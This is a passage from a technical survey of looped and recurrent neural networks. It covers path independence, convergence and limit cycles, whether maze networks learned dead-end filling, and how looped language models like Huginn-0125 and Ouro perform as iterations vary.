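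Labovich proves a related limit on networks without recall, whether or not they are path independent. For almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated from one another. They depend only on the weights, so the problem can only determine which one the network reaches. When a fixed point attracts nearby states, the effect of a small change in the problem fades exponentially with more iterations, which leaves little training signal for improving which point is selected. With recall, the fixed point can shift smoothly as the problem changes.

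### Contraction, convergence and correctness

The contractions that Bear and colleagues built are always path independent, but a block can be path independent without being a contraction. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), and each iteration replaces it with (10*b*, *x*), where *x* is the input. Two states that differ by 1 in *b* differ by 10 after one iteration, so the block magnifies differences. After two iterations, however, every starting state leads to (10*x*, *x*).

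Anil and colleagues left their blocks unconstrained because it was unclear whether forcing them to be contractions would limit what a network can compute. Their networks could have learned several fixed points for one problem, or none, but many learned path-independent solutions.

Labovich considers a weaker condition, under which differences between states near the fixed point eventually shrink. States that start close enough to the fixed point then reach the same final state, but the proof doesn't establish how close they must be. Outer normalization, which rescales the internal array after every iteration, made the condition easier to meet. The best networks with it beat the best ones without by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

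A path-independent network can settle into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states, instead of a single state. For example, a block with a positive input *x* and state *z* could return −*x* when *z* is zero or more and *x* when *z* is negative. With *x* = 3, the state alternates between 3 and −3 from every starting state. If the output layer takes the absolute value of the state, the answer is 3 at every iteration.

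A network can settle without being path independent. For example, the rule *z* → *z* settles immediately, but its final state depends on where it started. A path-independent network can also be wrong. The rule *z* → (*z* + 7)/2 converges to 7 from every starting state, whatever the problem. This is why the hypothesis applies only to networks that have fitted their training data.

### The Asymptotic Alignment score

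To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues start the network on one problem from the final state of another. For two problems, the Asymptotic Alignment score works as follows:

1. Start both problems from a state of all zeros, run the network, and save the two final states.
2. Swap the final states, so that each problem starts from the state reached on the other, and run the network again.
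3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity between its two final states. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Average the two similarities.

Suppose the problems are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the task is to copy the problem. One block uses the rule *z* ← (*z* + *x*)/2. Starting from zero, it approaches (1, 0) on the first problem and (0, 1) on the second. After the swap, the first problem starts from the second's final state, (0, 1), and moves through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) back toward (1, 0). The second likewise returns to (0, 1), so the score is 1.

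Another block copies *x* if *z* is zero and otherwise keeps *z*. It also gives both correct answers from zero, in a single step. After the swap, however, the first problem starts from (0, 1) and stays there, at right angles to its earlier answer, and the second stays at (1, 0), so the score is 0. This block receives the problem at every iteration, so recall alone does not make it path independent.

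The score depends on how long the network runs. With one iteration in each run, the averaging block scores 0.89 because its final state still depends on its starting state. The score also ignores the length of the state vector, so a network that ended at (1, 0) from one start and (5, 0) from another would still score 1. Finally, the score compares single states rather than whole cycles. If the alternating block runs for an odd number of iterations, its two final states have opposite signs and the score is −1, although the block is path independent. These constructed cases show that the score measures path independence only approximately.

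Anil and colleagues chose it because it needs only two runs and can compare networks whose states differ in scale. It also tests starting states that are far apart, whereas measuring sensitivity to small changes would test only nearby ones.

### Scores and accuracy

Anil and colleagues trained groups of 12 networks on prefix sums, varying the number of iterations, the learning rate, the treatment of the weights, and the methods for finding fixed points and computing gradients. They then tested each network on 1,500 strings of 16 to 256 bits, using up to 512 iterations. Networks with higher path-independence scores were more accurate, both overall and at each string length. Low-scoring networks lost accuracy when run for many iterations, even on strings of the training length. The same pattern appeared on mazes, blurred images of digits, matrix inversion and a small graph task.

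Instability may partly explain this correlation, because a network whose state grows without limit on long strings will have both a low score and low accuracy.

The researchers also searched for starting states that would push a network as far as possible from its usual final state. They used 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
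|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Maze, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sum, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sum, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

A path-dependent network can therefore look fairly reliable from its usual starting state but fail completely from another. The search found no damaging starting states for the high-scoring networks, which also supports the score as a measure of path independence, though a limited search cannot prove that none exist.

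The two maze networks also differed in their iteration counts. The path-dependent one trained with 8 iterations and ran for at most 12 in the test, while the path-independent one trained with 32 and ran for up to 500. If a bad start took 100 iterations to correct, only the path-independent network could run long enough to recover. Anil and colleagues chose the limit of 12 because it gave the path-dependent network its best accuracy among the values they tried, which went up to 60. Even so, the table does not isolate the effect of path independence.

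### Changing path independence through training

To test for a causal effect, Anil and colleagues took the 12 prefix-sum networks that used plain repetition and ordinary gradients and retrained them in three ways.

In the random-start version, the network had to produce the correct answer from a starting state of zeros on half of the training examples and from random noise on the other half. In the random-depth version, the number of iterations changed from one training step to the next. Both versions raised the alignment scores and improved accuracy on strings of the training length and on longer ones.

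The remaining version instead discouraged path independence. For each problem, training ran the network from three random starts and penalized similar final states. Path-independence scores and accuracy both fell, roughly along the trend line for the other networks.

Accuracy moved in the expected direction both when the researchers increased path independence and when they reduced it, so these results are hard to explain as a coincidence among the original networks. But each change could also have affected accuracy in another way.

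Random depths are the least clear case. Half of the original networks trained with 6 iterations and half with 32, an average of 19. In the random-depth version, half drew the number of iterations from a range of 3 to 63 and half from 32 to 64, an average of about 40. The retrained networks therefore had roughly twice as many iterations per training step, which alone could have helped them learn a procedure for longer strings. Like progressive loss, varying the depth also discourages behavior tied to a particular iteration, which could improve accuracy whether or not the network forgets its starting state.

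*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that training with random depths can fail to make a network stable. It measures whether a small disturbance to the state of a looped language model shrinks or grows. A ratio above 1 means it grows. Training one model with varying depths instead of a fixed depth lowered the ratio only from 1.069 to 1.053. Growth of small disturbances does not rule out path independence, and this was a different kind of network, so the result is only a reason for caution.

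The random-start experiment is cleaner because it left the number of iterations unchanged. Its most informative networks trained with only 6 iterations. When they ran for 6 iterations, their alignment scores were low, and some did poorly even on training-length strings. When they ran for many more, their scores rose, and they solved training-length strings perfectly and 64-bit strings almost perfectly. Learning to make progress from any state had evidently prepared them to run for much longer than they did in training. However, noise can also help training in general by exposing the block to more varied inputs, and the experiment does not separate that effect from path independence.

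The penalty has a similar problem. It pushes a network to represent one correct answer in several dissimilar states, which may itself make the task harder. The retraining experiments make it plausible that path independence plays a causal role on prefix sums, and the random starts are the best evidence for this. The experiments don't establish how large that role is or whether it extends to other problems.

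A later comparison suggests that random starts do not always help. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares looped language models that differ only in whether the state starts as noise. Random starts improved results by more than one point on two of ten benchmarks and reduced them by more than one point on four. The comparison did not measure path independence or accuracy beyond the training depth, so it does not test the hypothesis.

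Path independence does not guarantee extrapolation. The contractions of Bear and colleagues were path-independent by design but still failed to extrapolate on some problems.

### Checking individual answers

Anil and colleagues also compared alignment with correctness for each string, using the 12 networks trained with random starts. Alignment was mostly high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. A user who doesn't know the correct answer could therefore run a network from several starts and distrust its answer if the final states disagree.

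Low alignment in these networks almost always came from runs in which the state diverged. Checking alignment is therefore a good way to detect instability, but it cannot detect when a network consistently settles on the same wrong answer. The networks trained with random starts were also the most accurate group, so the check may work less well on others.

### Networks that keep moving after solving the problem

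A network can have a high alignment score even if its state has not settled. In the study by Anil and colleagues, one maze network's state was still changing substantially when it stopped on 9×9 mazes, yet the network solved 99.96% of them and had an alignment score of 0.96. With ten times as many iterations on 25×25 mazes, it came much closer to a fixed point, so it did not need to settle within the training limit to settle later.

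Some networks never settled. Anil and colleagues ran another maze network both by plain repetition and with Broyden's method. The two methods led to different limit cycles, but their accuracies were 99.98% and 99.97%, and the alignment score was 0.99. For individual mazes in limit cycles, the state moved by roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of its size, too little to affect the alignment score noticeably.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) looked at these cycles more closely in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested DT-Net, a maze network from Bansal and colleagues with recall and progressive loss, and PI-Net, an equilibrium model from Anil and colleagues, both trained on 9×9 mazes. For 100 mazes of each size, they recorded the internal states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400.

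They then used a method from topology to classify the shape the states formed. The method places a small ball around each recorded state. If the network has settled, the balls merge into one clump. If it alternates between two states, they form two clumps, and if it moves around a loop, they form a ring. Counting the clumps and rings distinguishes these cases without inspecting thousands of dimensions by eye.

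The table shows how many of the 100 DT-Net runs at each maze size ended in each pattern.

| Long-run behavior | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation between two states | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternation between two rings | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On nearly every maze, the change in DT-Net's state between iterations leveled off above zero. Bansal and colleagues had seen these changes shrink in their own networks and concluded that the state approaches a fixed point. Even so, after 3,000 iterations DT-Net had solved every test maze up to 99×99 whose starting square was at a dead end, as in training. Its state kept changing, but only among states that the output layer maps to the same picture.

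PI-Net reached a fixed point in every run but failed to solve some mazes larger than 59×59. Running it for 3,000 iterations instead of 1,000 did not change its accuracy. Knutson and colleagues found no relationship between the type of long-run behavior and accuracy.

The comparison between the networks is not quite even, because PI-Net used Broyden's method, a solver designed to find a fixed point. One of the solver's settings limits how much information from earlier steps it can use. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when this was set to 40, apparently the original value. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000, which improved accuracy but used more memory. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the solver rather than from what the network learned.

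Limit cycles can also keep a program from stopping, because many programs iterate until the change between successive states falls below a small threshold. A network that alternates between two states never meets this condition, even if it found the right answer thousands of iterations earlier. A program could instead compare successive answers, or compare each state with the one two iterations before, though the second method would miss longer cycles.

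Knutson and colleagues did not restart DT-Net from different states, so their results don't show whether it reaches the same cycle from every starting state on a given maze. Bansal and colleagues compared answers rather than long-run states in their maze-swapping experiments, so their results make a single cycle per maze plausible but don't establish it.

### Fixed points in looped language models

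*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model, later known as Huginn-0125, that repeats its layers and starts each run from random noise. In a few examples, the internal states for many tokens (the pieces of text the model processes) settled at fixed points. Others moved in orbits, and some drifted in one direction. The same patterns appeared from several random starts, which the researchers took as evidence of path independence.

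This fits the definition in the case of the orbits and fixed points. The drifting tokens are less clear, because states can move in the same direction without converging. For example, the rule *x* → *x* + 1 moves every number in the same direction, but the distance between any two numbers stays the same.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models over 128 iterations. Huginn-0125 and two others quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro, which has no recall, kept drifting. In untrained models, every version without recall was unstable, and adding recall stabilized the loop under most normalization schemes. Recall did not help with Ouro's own normalization, however, so Ouro's drift may have more than one cause.

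Blayney and colleagues call the behavior of the settled models a cyclic trajectory, but it differs from DT-Net's alternation. The state changes from layer to layer within the block, but at any given layer it is the same on every iteration, so the whole block has reached a fixed point.

It is still unknown whether the orbits serve a purpose. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) suggests that they could either carry part of the computation or be slowly fading oscillations that continue after the useful work has finished. Seeing the same orbit from several starting states does not distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would need to suppress the motion and check whether the answers get worse.

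## Whether the network has learned an algorithm

Bansal and colleagues write that their maze network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm". The phrase "learned an algorithm" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

- The network is correct at every size. Given enough iterations, it solves a 500×500 maze as reliably as a 9×9 one.
- The network is correct on every valid problem, including problems that differ from the training set in ways other than size, such as mazes with two routes.
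- The network carries out identifiable steps, which a person could write down and check.

Knutson and colleagues count a network as having learned an algorithm only if the algorithm is correct, interpretable and able to scale to harder problems. A rule can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a rule of always moving straight toward the exit of a maze has clear steps but fails at the first wall. Another rule might solve mazes of any size, but only those with one route.

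### From larger problems to a general method

The usual argument that these networks learn algorithms starts from their success on large problems:

1. After training on small problems, the network solves much larger ones.
2. A mapping that works only at the training size could not do this.
3. Every iteration uses the same weights, so the network must be repeating one useful step.
4. The larger problems test everything that a correct method has to handle.

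If all this holds, the network has learned a general algorithm.

The networks do solve larger prefix sums and mazes, but success at several sizes does not guarantee success at the next. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced progressive loss with a loss that penalized long run times. The resulting maze networks scored over 99% on their 9×9 training mazes and 93.8% on 33×33 mazes, but solved none of the 59×59 test mazes. The results up to 33×33 alone might have suggested that the networks had learned a method that works at every size. They may have learned a correct step that became unstable over long runs, or a step that was slightly wrong from the beginning.

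Success at new sizes rules out a mapping tied to the training size, but the network could still have learned a rule that works at many sizes because of some other regularity in the problems. Shared weights also don't guarantee a single repeated step, because the block's output depends on its internal state as well. That state could record how far the computation has progressed, making the block behave differently in early and late iterations. Progressive loss discourages such behavior, but it doesn't show what the repeated step is.

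The argument is weakest in assuming that larger problems fully test whether the network has learned an algorithm. The large test mazes came from the same generator as the small training mazes, so they shared every regularity except size.

### Mazes with only one route

The maze generator uses randomized depth-first search. It starts on one square of a grid, moves to a random unvisited neighbor, and opens the wall between them. When it has no unvisited neighbor, it backtracks until it reaches a square that has one. Because each opening leads to a new square, the finished maze has no loops, and exactly one route joins any two squares.

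A 9×9 maze contains 25 of these grid squares, and the other positions are walls or openings between them. Joining all 25 squares without a loop takes 24 openings. An opening could go in 40 places, so the other 16 remain walls. The generator also puts the start at a dead end, with only one open neighbor.

Dead-end filling solves such a maze by repeatedly closing dead ends other than the start and the goal. The left-hand maze below is the earlier 5×5 example, and the right-hand maze has one more opening, just above E. Each number shows the pass on which the method closes that square.

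```
One route          One wall opened

S . . # 1          S . . # 1
# # . # 2          # # . # 2
3 4 . . .          3 4 . . .
2 # # # .          2 # . # .
1 # E . .          1 # E . .
```

On the left, the rule leaves open the 11 squares of the only route. On the right, the new opening shortens the best route to 7 squares, but the rule closes the same six squares as before and leaves 12 open. The opening has created a ring of eight squares, each with at least two open neighbors, so none of them becomes a dead end. The output contains both the short route and the long one because nothing in the rule selects between them.

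A loop anywhere in the maze causes this failure. Even a ring at the far end of a side passage remains, along with the passage leading to it. The rule still works if the start moves. If S were in the center of the left-hand maze, where three passages meet, the rule would still find the route in four passes.

A maze network could plausibly learn dead-end filling, since it only requires repeating one local rule. A network that used it should fail predictably on loops and be unaffected by the position of the start.

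### Changing the start and adding loops

Knutson and colleagues tested both kinds of change on DT-Net and PI-Net, which have about 780,000 weights each. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length.

In one test, the start could be almost anywhere in the maze. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Some of these starts were still dead ends, and accuracy fell as the number of open neighbors rose, so the averages understate the drop for starts with several open neighbors. Running the networks for longer did not help.

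The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew. This suggests a fault near the start, because a fault in the repeated step would have more chances to cause errors in a large maze. The wrong pixels were often in or next to the start square. However, some answers lacked large parts of the route, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed.

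To add loops, the researchers opened each remaining wall with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. With 16 closed walls in a 9×9 maze, a probability of 1% produces a loop in about 15% of mazes, and 4% produces one in about half. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 closed walls, so a probability of 0.1% produces a loop in about 91% of them.

Both networks lost accuracy rapidly once percolation rose above zero, and running them for more than 30 iterations did not help. In the 2024 version of the paper, Knutson and colleagues reported that both networks failed on any maze with a loop. They treated this failure mainly as a limit on extrapolation and mentioned dead-end filling only briefly.

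The published version, from 2026, examines the wrong answers more closely. It compares DT-Net's output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including cases where both gave the same wrong answer.

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops are evidence that it learned dead-end filling. Such a maze allows many wrong answers, and DT-Net usually gave the one that dead-end filling gives. This evidence is weaker for mazes with many loops. They have few dead ends, so a network that returned every open square would often give the same answer as dead-end filling. Agreement on loop-free mazes is no evidence of a particular method, because all correct solvers give the same answer there.

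PI-Net's answers rarely matched the output of dead-end filling exactly, but they often looked like that output with some segments missing. Knutson and colleagues suggest that PI-Net learned a less successful approximation of the same rule.

The researchers answer their question with "partially". When the start is a dead end, DT-Net succeeds and fails as dead-end filling does. With other starts, it also fails on loop-free mazes, which dead-end filling would solve. The researchers say DT-Net "emulates" the algorithm, meaning the outputs agree. Matching the network's intermediate states to the algorithm's steps would be stronger evidence that it has learned the algorithm.

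### Watching the maze network work

Some evidence about those steps comes from *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about 2023 work at the research organization FAR AI. The researcher retrained Bansal and colleagues' maze network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze, and plotted its output over 40 iterations.

In these plots, the network seems to begin by marking obvious dead ends as off the route and the two ends of the maze as on it. Both kinds of mark then spread along the passages. At a junction, the marks stop until only one passage remains undecided. The junction then becomes part of the route if an on-route mark has reached it, and a dead end if all the marks are off-route. The researcher worked out this description before learning that the method was already known as dead-end filling.

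This is an interpretation of one maze, but another recurrent maze solver shows a similar pattern. *NeuralSolver* (2024) plots how much each part of that network changes between iterations. On mazes as large as 61×61, the solver appears to work inward from the dead ends, and the area near the player settles last.

The recovery tests by Bansal and colleagues count against the simplest version of this account. Dead-end filling, as usually stated, never reopens a square it has closed. Yet when a maze network received the internal array from another maze, it still found the right route, so it must have reopened squares that were walls or dead ends in the other maze.

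A slightly different rule could do this. Each open square records which directions lead to at least one end of the maze, using only what its neighbors have recorded about the passages beyond them. A dead end has nothing beyond it, so correct information spreads inward from there and replaces any errors left from another maze. A square belongs to the route if it is an end or if ends lie in at least two directions. This rule gives the same final picture as dead-end filling, even on mazes with loops, because the information travels all the way around each loop. It would therefore fit both the recovery tests and DT-Net's mistakes, but these experiments do not show whether the network uses it.

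### Training on mazes with loops

Every training maze had only one route, so training never required the networks to learn which of two routes is shorter. In a maze without loops, the shortest route is the same as the path that dead-end filling leaves open. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent on new problems but does something other than what its designers intended.

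Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different levels of percolation. The networks included a DT-Net, a simpler equilibrium model called IT-Net, and a 30-layer feed-forward network. Raising percolation from 0 to 1% greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. They call this increase in percolation very small, though at 1% about one training maze in seven would contain a loop.

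Despite this improvement, the networks generalized less well to larger mazes as percolation in training rose, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm that the researchers could identify. The DT-Net trained on mazes without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly.

One possible reason is that finding shortest routes requires storing more information about each square. Dead-end filling only needs to record whether each square is open or closed. A simple local method for shortest routes counts up from the start, giving each square a number one higher than its lowest-numbered neighbor. In a large maze, these numbers exceed any in a 9×9 maze, so the network would have to handle values that never occurred in training.

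A network trained only on loop-free mazes can learn a rule other than dead-end filling. IT-Net did better on mazes with loops than the other networks trained only on loop-free mazes. In one published example, it returned a valid path of length 11 where the shortest had length 8, whereas dead-end filling would have returned the whole loop. The training mazes are therefore consistent with more than one rule, and the architecture or training method can affect which one a network learns.

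### Prefix sums and chess

In the 2021 experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the digits of a prefix-sum answer settled from left to right, as one would expect if the network carried a running total along the string.

However, the limited receptive field forces much of this order, whatever method the network uses. For example, each position could count the ones in a window that grows leftward with every iteration. The digits would still settle from left to right, even though no position would use its neighbor's answer.

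The bit-flipping test by Bansal and colleagues is more revealing, because the network recovered faster when the flipped bit was near the end. A network that restarted the calculation would take equally long wherever the flip occurred. The difference suggests that the network keeps the digits to the left of the flipped bit, which are still correct, and passes the correction to the right. This is consistent with computing a running total, although the limit on how fast information travels also contributes to the pattern.

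Every string of bits is a valid prefix-sum problem with one correct answer, so prefix sums have no counterpart to loops. But random test strings rarely include unusual cases, such as long runs of identical bits. Fewer than one in a hundred random 512-bit strings contains 16 identical bits in a row. High accuracy on random strings is therefore little evidence that a network can solve a string of 512 ones, which a true running-total procedure would handle easily.

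The chess results give less support for any of the three meanings. The board has a fixed size, so the experiments cannot test whether a method works at every size. The gains from recall and progressive loss were modest, and Bansal and colleagues did not identify the steps that led to the successful answers. Extra iterations might help a network calculate possible moves, or they might improve a guess based on familiar patterns.

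### Algorithms for a restricted class

A defender of these networks can reply that an algorithm does not have to solve every version of a problem. Binary search finds a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly discarding half of the remaining names. It fails on a shuffled list but is still an algorithm. Dead-end filling is likewise a correct algorithm for loop-free mazes, so DT-Net's failures on loops do not show that it lacks an algorithm.

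This reply is good if someone can define the class of problems without looking at the network's results. If the class is "the mazes that DT-Net solves", every network has learned an algorithm for something. "Mazes without loops" is a proper definition, but DT-Net failed 28% of the 9×9 mazes in the test with unrestricted starts, and all of those were loop-free. Limiting the class to mazes that start at a dead end removes these failures. But dead-end filling does not need that limit, so DT-Net must be doing something at least slightly different from dead-end filling.

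The same rule can be an algorithm for one task and a shortcut for another. Dead-end filling is a correct way to solve mazes without loops, but it is a shortcut for finding shortest routes in general. It works on mazes of any size only because the generator leaves out loops.

Researchers could test whether DT-Net follows this rule or only produces similar answers by using cases where the two possibilities predict different outputs. If they blocked the only route through a maze, dead-end filling would close every square except the start and the goal. A network that had learned what typical routes look like might still draw part of a path. Researchers could also use the intermediate outputs to compare how long side passages take to close across thousands of mazes. Under dead-end filling, a passage of 40 squares should take about twice as long as one of 20.

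Researchers could test the mechanism further by changing the internal array directly. If they altered the part that seems to mark one square as a dead end, the neighboring squares should change according to the proposed rule. Finding the rule in the network's weights would be the most complete evidence, and researchers have attempted this with a Sokoban-playing network.

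## Language models and puzzle solvers that reuse their layers

Researchers have built the same kind of loop into transformers, and they often report that more iterations give better results. That can mean three different things:

- More iterations help up to the number used in training.
- They keep helping beyond that number.
- They let the network solve problems harder than any in training.

The best maze networks of Bansal and colleagues did all three, but a transformer can do one without the others. For example, it may need every iteration it trained with but get worse when run for more, or it may gain from extra iterations on problems no harder than those it trained on.

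Transformers also differ from the convolutional maze networks because each position can use information from every earlier position in the text within a single layer, and in some designs from later positions too. They therefore don't need extra iterations to widen the receptive field. As with chess on a fixed board, extra iterations can help only if the problem takes more steps of computation.

### A language model with a random number of iterations

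*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, describes Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion weights trained on about 800 billion tokens. A prelude of two layers turns the text into an internal array, a block of four layers repeats, and a coda of two layers turns the final array into probabilities for the next token. With *r* iterations, the effective depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2, or 132 layers for 32 iterations. The model has recall, and its internal array starts as random noise. It runs all the iterations before it chooses the next token, and they produce no text.

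During training, the program draws a new number of iterations for each small batch of text, averaging about 32. Most draws are lower, but a few are much higher, and the published formula implies that roughly one in twenty exceeds 64. Gradients pass through only the last eight iterations, so a long run takes no more memory than a short one. As in progressive loss, the block has to improve whatever state the earlier iterations left.

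A model with a built-in loop can still learn not to use it. In the first full-scale training run, the hidden state became almost identical at every token, and learning stalled. The second run recovered from a similar start, but the looped block learned to ignore the state it received, so the model predicted text equally well after 1 iteration and 32. The third run succeeded with different normalization and a lower learning rate.

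Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the iteration number, but the resulting models could not extrapolate. This fits the earlier concern about behavior tied to a particular iteration. It may not be a general rule, though, because *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer that receives the iteration number and still lets users raise the number of iterations after training.

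The table shows Huginn's accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

| Test | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 23.3% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 36.1% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 65.2% |

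The model's accuracy on SciQ, which mostly requires remembering facts, stopped rising after 16 iterations. GSM8K is a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the model solved none of these problems after one iteration and 35% after 32.

The jump in the HellaSwag score between 16 and 32 iterations is doubtful, because the same paper reports elsewhere that the score is close to its peak after eight. The table may mix two ways of scoring the answers.

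The useful number of iterations also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 iterations with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 or more examples. The model apparently used the extra iterations to process the extra examples.

These results are good evidence that more iterations help up to the number typically used in training, but there is much less evidence about going beyond it. The number of iterations varied during training, so even 64 were not new to the model. A version with averaged weights scored 38.6% on GSM8K at 64 iterations, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version at 32, but the two differ in both weights and number of iterations.

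It is also hard to say whether Huginn solved problems harder than those in its training data. Unlike mazes, the web pages, scientific writing, code and mathematics it trained on came with no measure of difficulty.

### Models trained for four iterations

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models called Ouro, both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Each runs its whole stack of layers four times, for effective depths of 96 and 192. The models match standard transformers of 4 and 8 billion weights on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

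Ouro makes a prediction after every iteration, along with a probability of stopping there. Training weights the error of each prediction by its stopping probability, so the model learns to answer after one, two, three or four iterations. Zhu and colleagues then ran it for up to eight iterations. The table gives the results on MMLU and, for versions fine-tuned to reason at length, on the mathematics and physics problems in OlympiadBench.

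| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B fine-tuned, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B fine-tuned, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

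The second iteration accounts for most of the improvement. After the fourth, accuracy on MMLU declines slowly, while the larger fine-tuned model loses almost half its OlympiadBench score by the eighth. Long answers may make overthinking more damaging, because the model repeats the loop for every token and a few bad tokens can ruin a solution. But the smaller fine-tuned model also writes long answers and loses only about five points.

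Zhu and colleagues had trained the smaller model with eight iterations for the first 3 trillion tokens, then reduced the number to four because training had become unstable. The early training with eight iterations did not prevent the later decline.

Ouro differs from Huginn in having no recall and in training mostly with a fixed maximum of four iterations. Either difference could make it less stable, but comparing the two models can't separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues do report that one measure kept improving past the fourth iteration, with the models giving less harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

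Zhu and colleagues also found that small models with and without a loop stored about the same amount of factual information, roughly two bits per weight, but the looped models were better at combining facts. One task used arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Given "+ × 5 6 7", for example, the model had to compute 5 × 6 + 7 = 37 and answer 14, without writing down any intermediate results.

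On expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with three layers repeated four times reached 92%. A model with 12 separate layers, which does about the same amount of computation, reached 35%, and three layers without repetition reached 11%. Two layers repeated six times reached 78%, but six layers repeated twice did no better than the 12 separate layers. These results show that looped models learned the task better, but they don't show whether the models could handle longer expressions, because the test expressions were only as long as the longest in training.

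*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also compares models trained to repeat a block of four layers between 1 and 12 times. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from one iteration to two helps about as much as going from six to twelve. Since each model trained with its own number of iterations, the pattern is not evidence of what happens when a user raises that number after training.

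Extra iterations also slow the model, because each one is another full pass through the block (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). They also take more memory, because transformers store intermediate results for earlier tokens and standard software keeps a separate copy for every iteration. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the copy from the last iteration while generating text. This cut the memory for these results to a quarter and left the GSM8K score at 79%. Keeping only the copy from the first iteration reduced the score to 19%.

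### Longer strings and longer chains

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks with a known step-by-step solution. One is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The answer is the last digit of the prefix-sum output, and the procedure described earlier finds it in *n* steps for a string of *n* bits.

Fan and colleagues call such tasks *n*-RASP-L problems. RASP-L is a small programming language without loops, whose programs correspond to operations that a fixed-depth transformer can carry out. An *n*-RASP-L problem is one that a program can solve by repeating a single RASP-L step a number of times that depends on the input's length. Copying a string and adding two binary numbers are also *n*-RASP-L problems.

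Training sets the number of iterations equal to the input's length, so the network must give the correct answer after 12 iterations for a 12-bit string and after 13 for a 13-bit string. The training data doesn't include the intermediate results. But because the same block must reach the answer in the set number of iterations at every length, the easiest thing for it to learn may be a step that works for all of them.

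Looped transformers trained on parity with up to 20 bits remained almost perfect on inputs of more than 40 bits. On copying and addition, standard transformers failed when the inputs were 10 digits longer than the longest in training, while looped ones were still nearly perfect. The standard transformers had 20 times as many layers as the block that the looped ones repeated, so they were not short of depth. Repeating the block 20 times for every input helped on some tasks, but less than matching the number of repetitions to the input's length.

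These networks therefore solved longer problems by running for more iterations than in training. However, the training data and the main tests specified the number of iterations for every example. Specifying this number shows the network how to divide the work into steps, but it limits the method to tasks where someone already knows a suitable number. The prefix-sum networks of Bansal and colleagues had no such guidance.

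Fan and colleagues also tried stopping at the iteration where the network was most confident. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, the networks tended to keep their answer once they found it, and choosing a stopping point for each input worked well. On parity and counting ones, their outputs kept changing after they reached the answer. For these tasks, choosing one stopping point for all strings of the same length worked better because it averages out mistakes in confidence. Removing recall generally hurt performance on longer inputs.

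*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses the same architecture and points out that the training loss applies only to the output at a chosen iteration, so training requires a way to choose that iteration.

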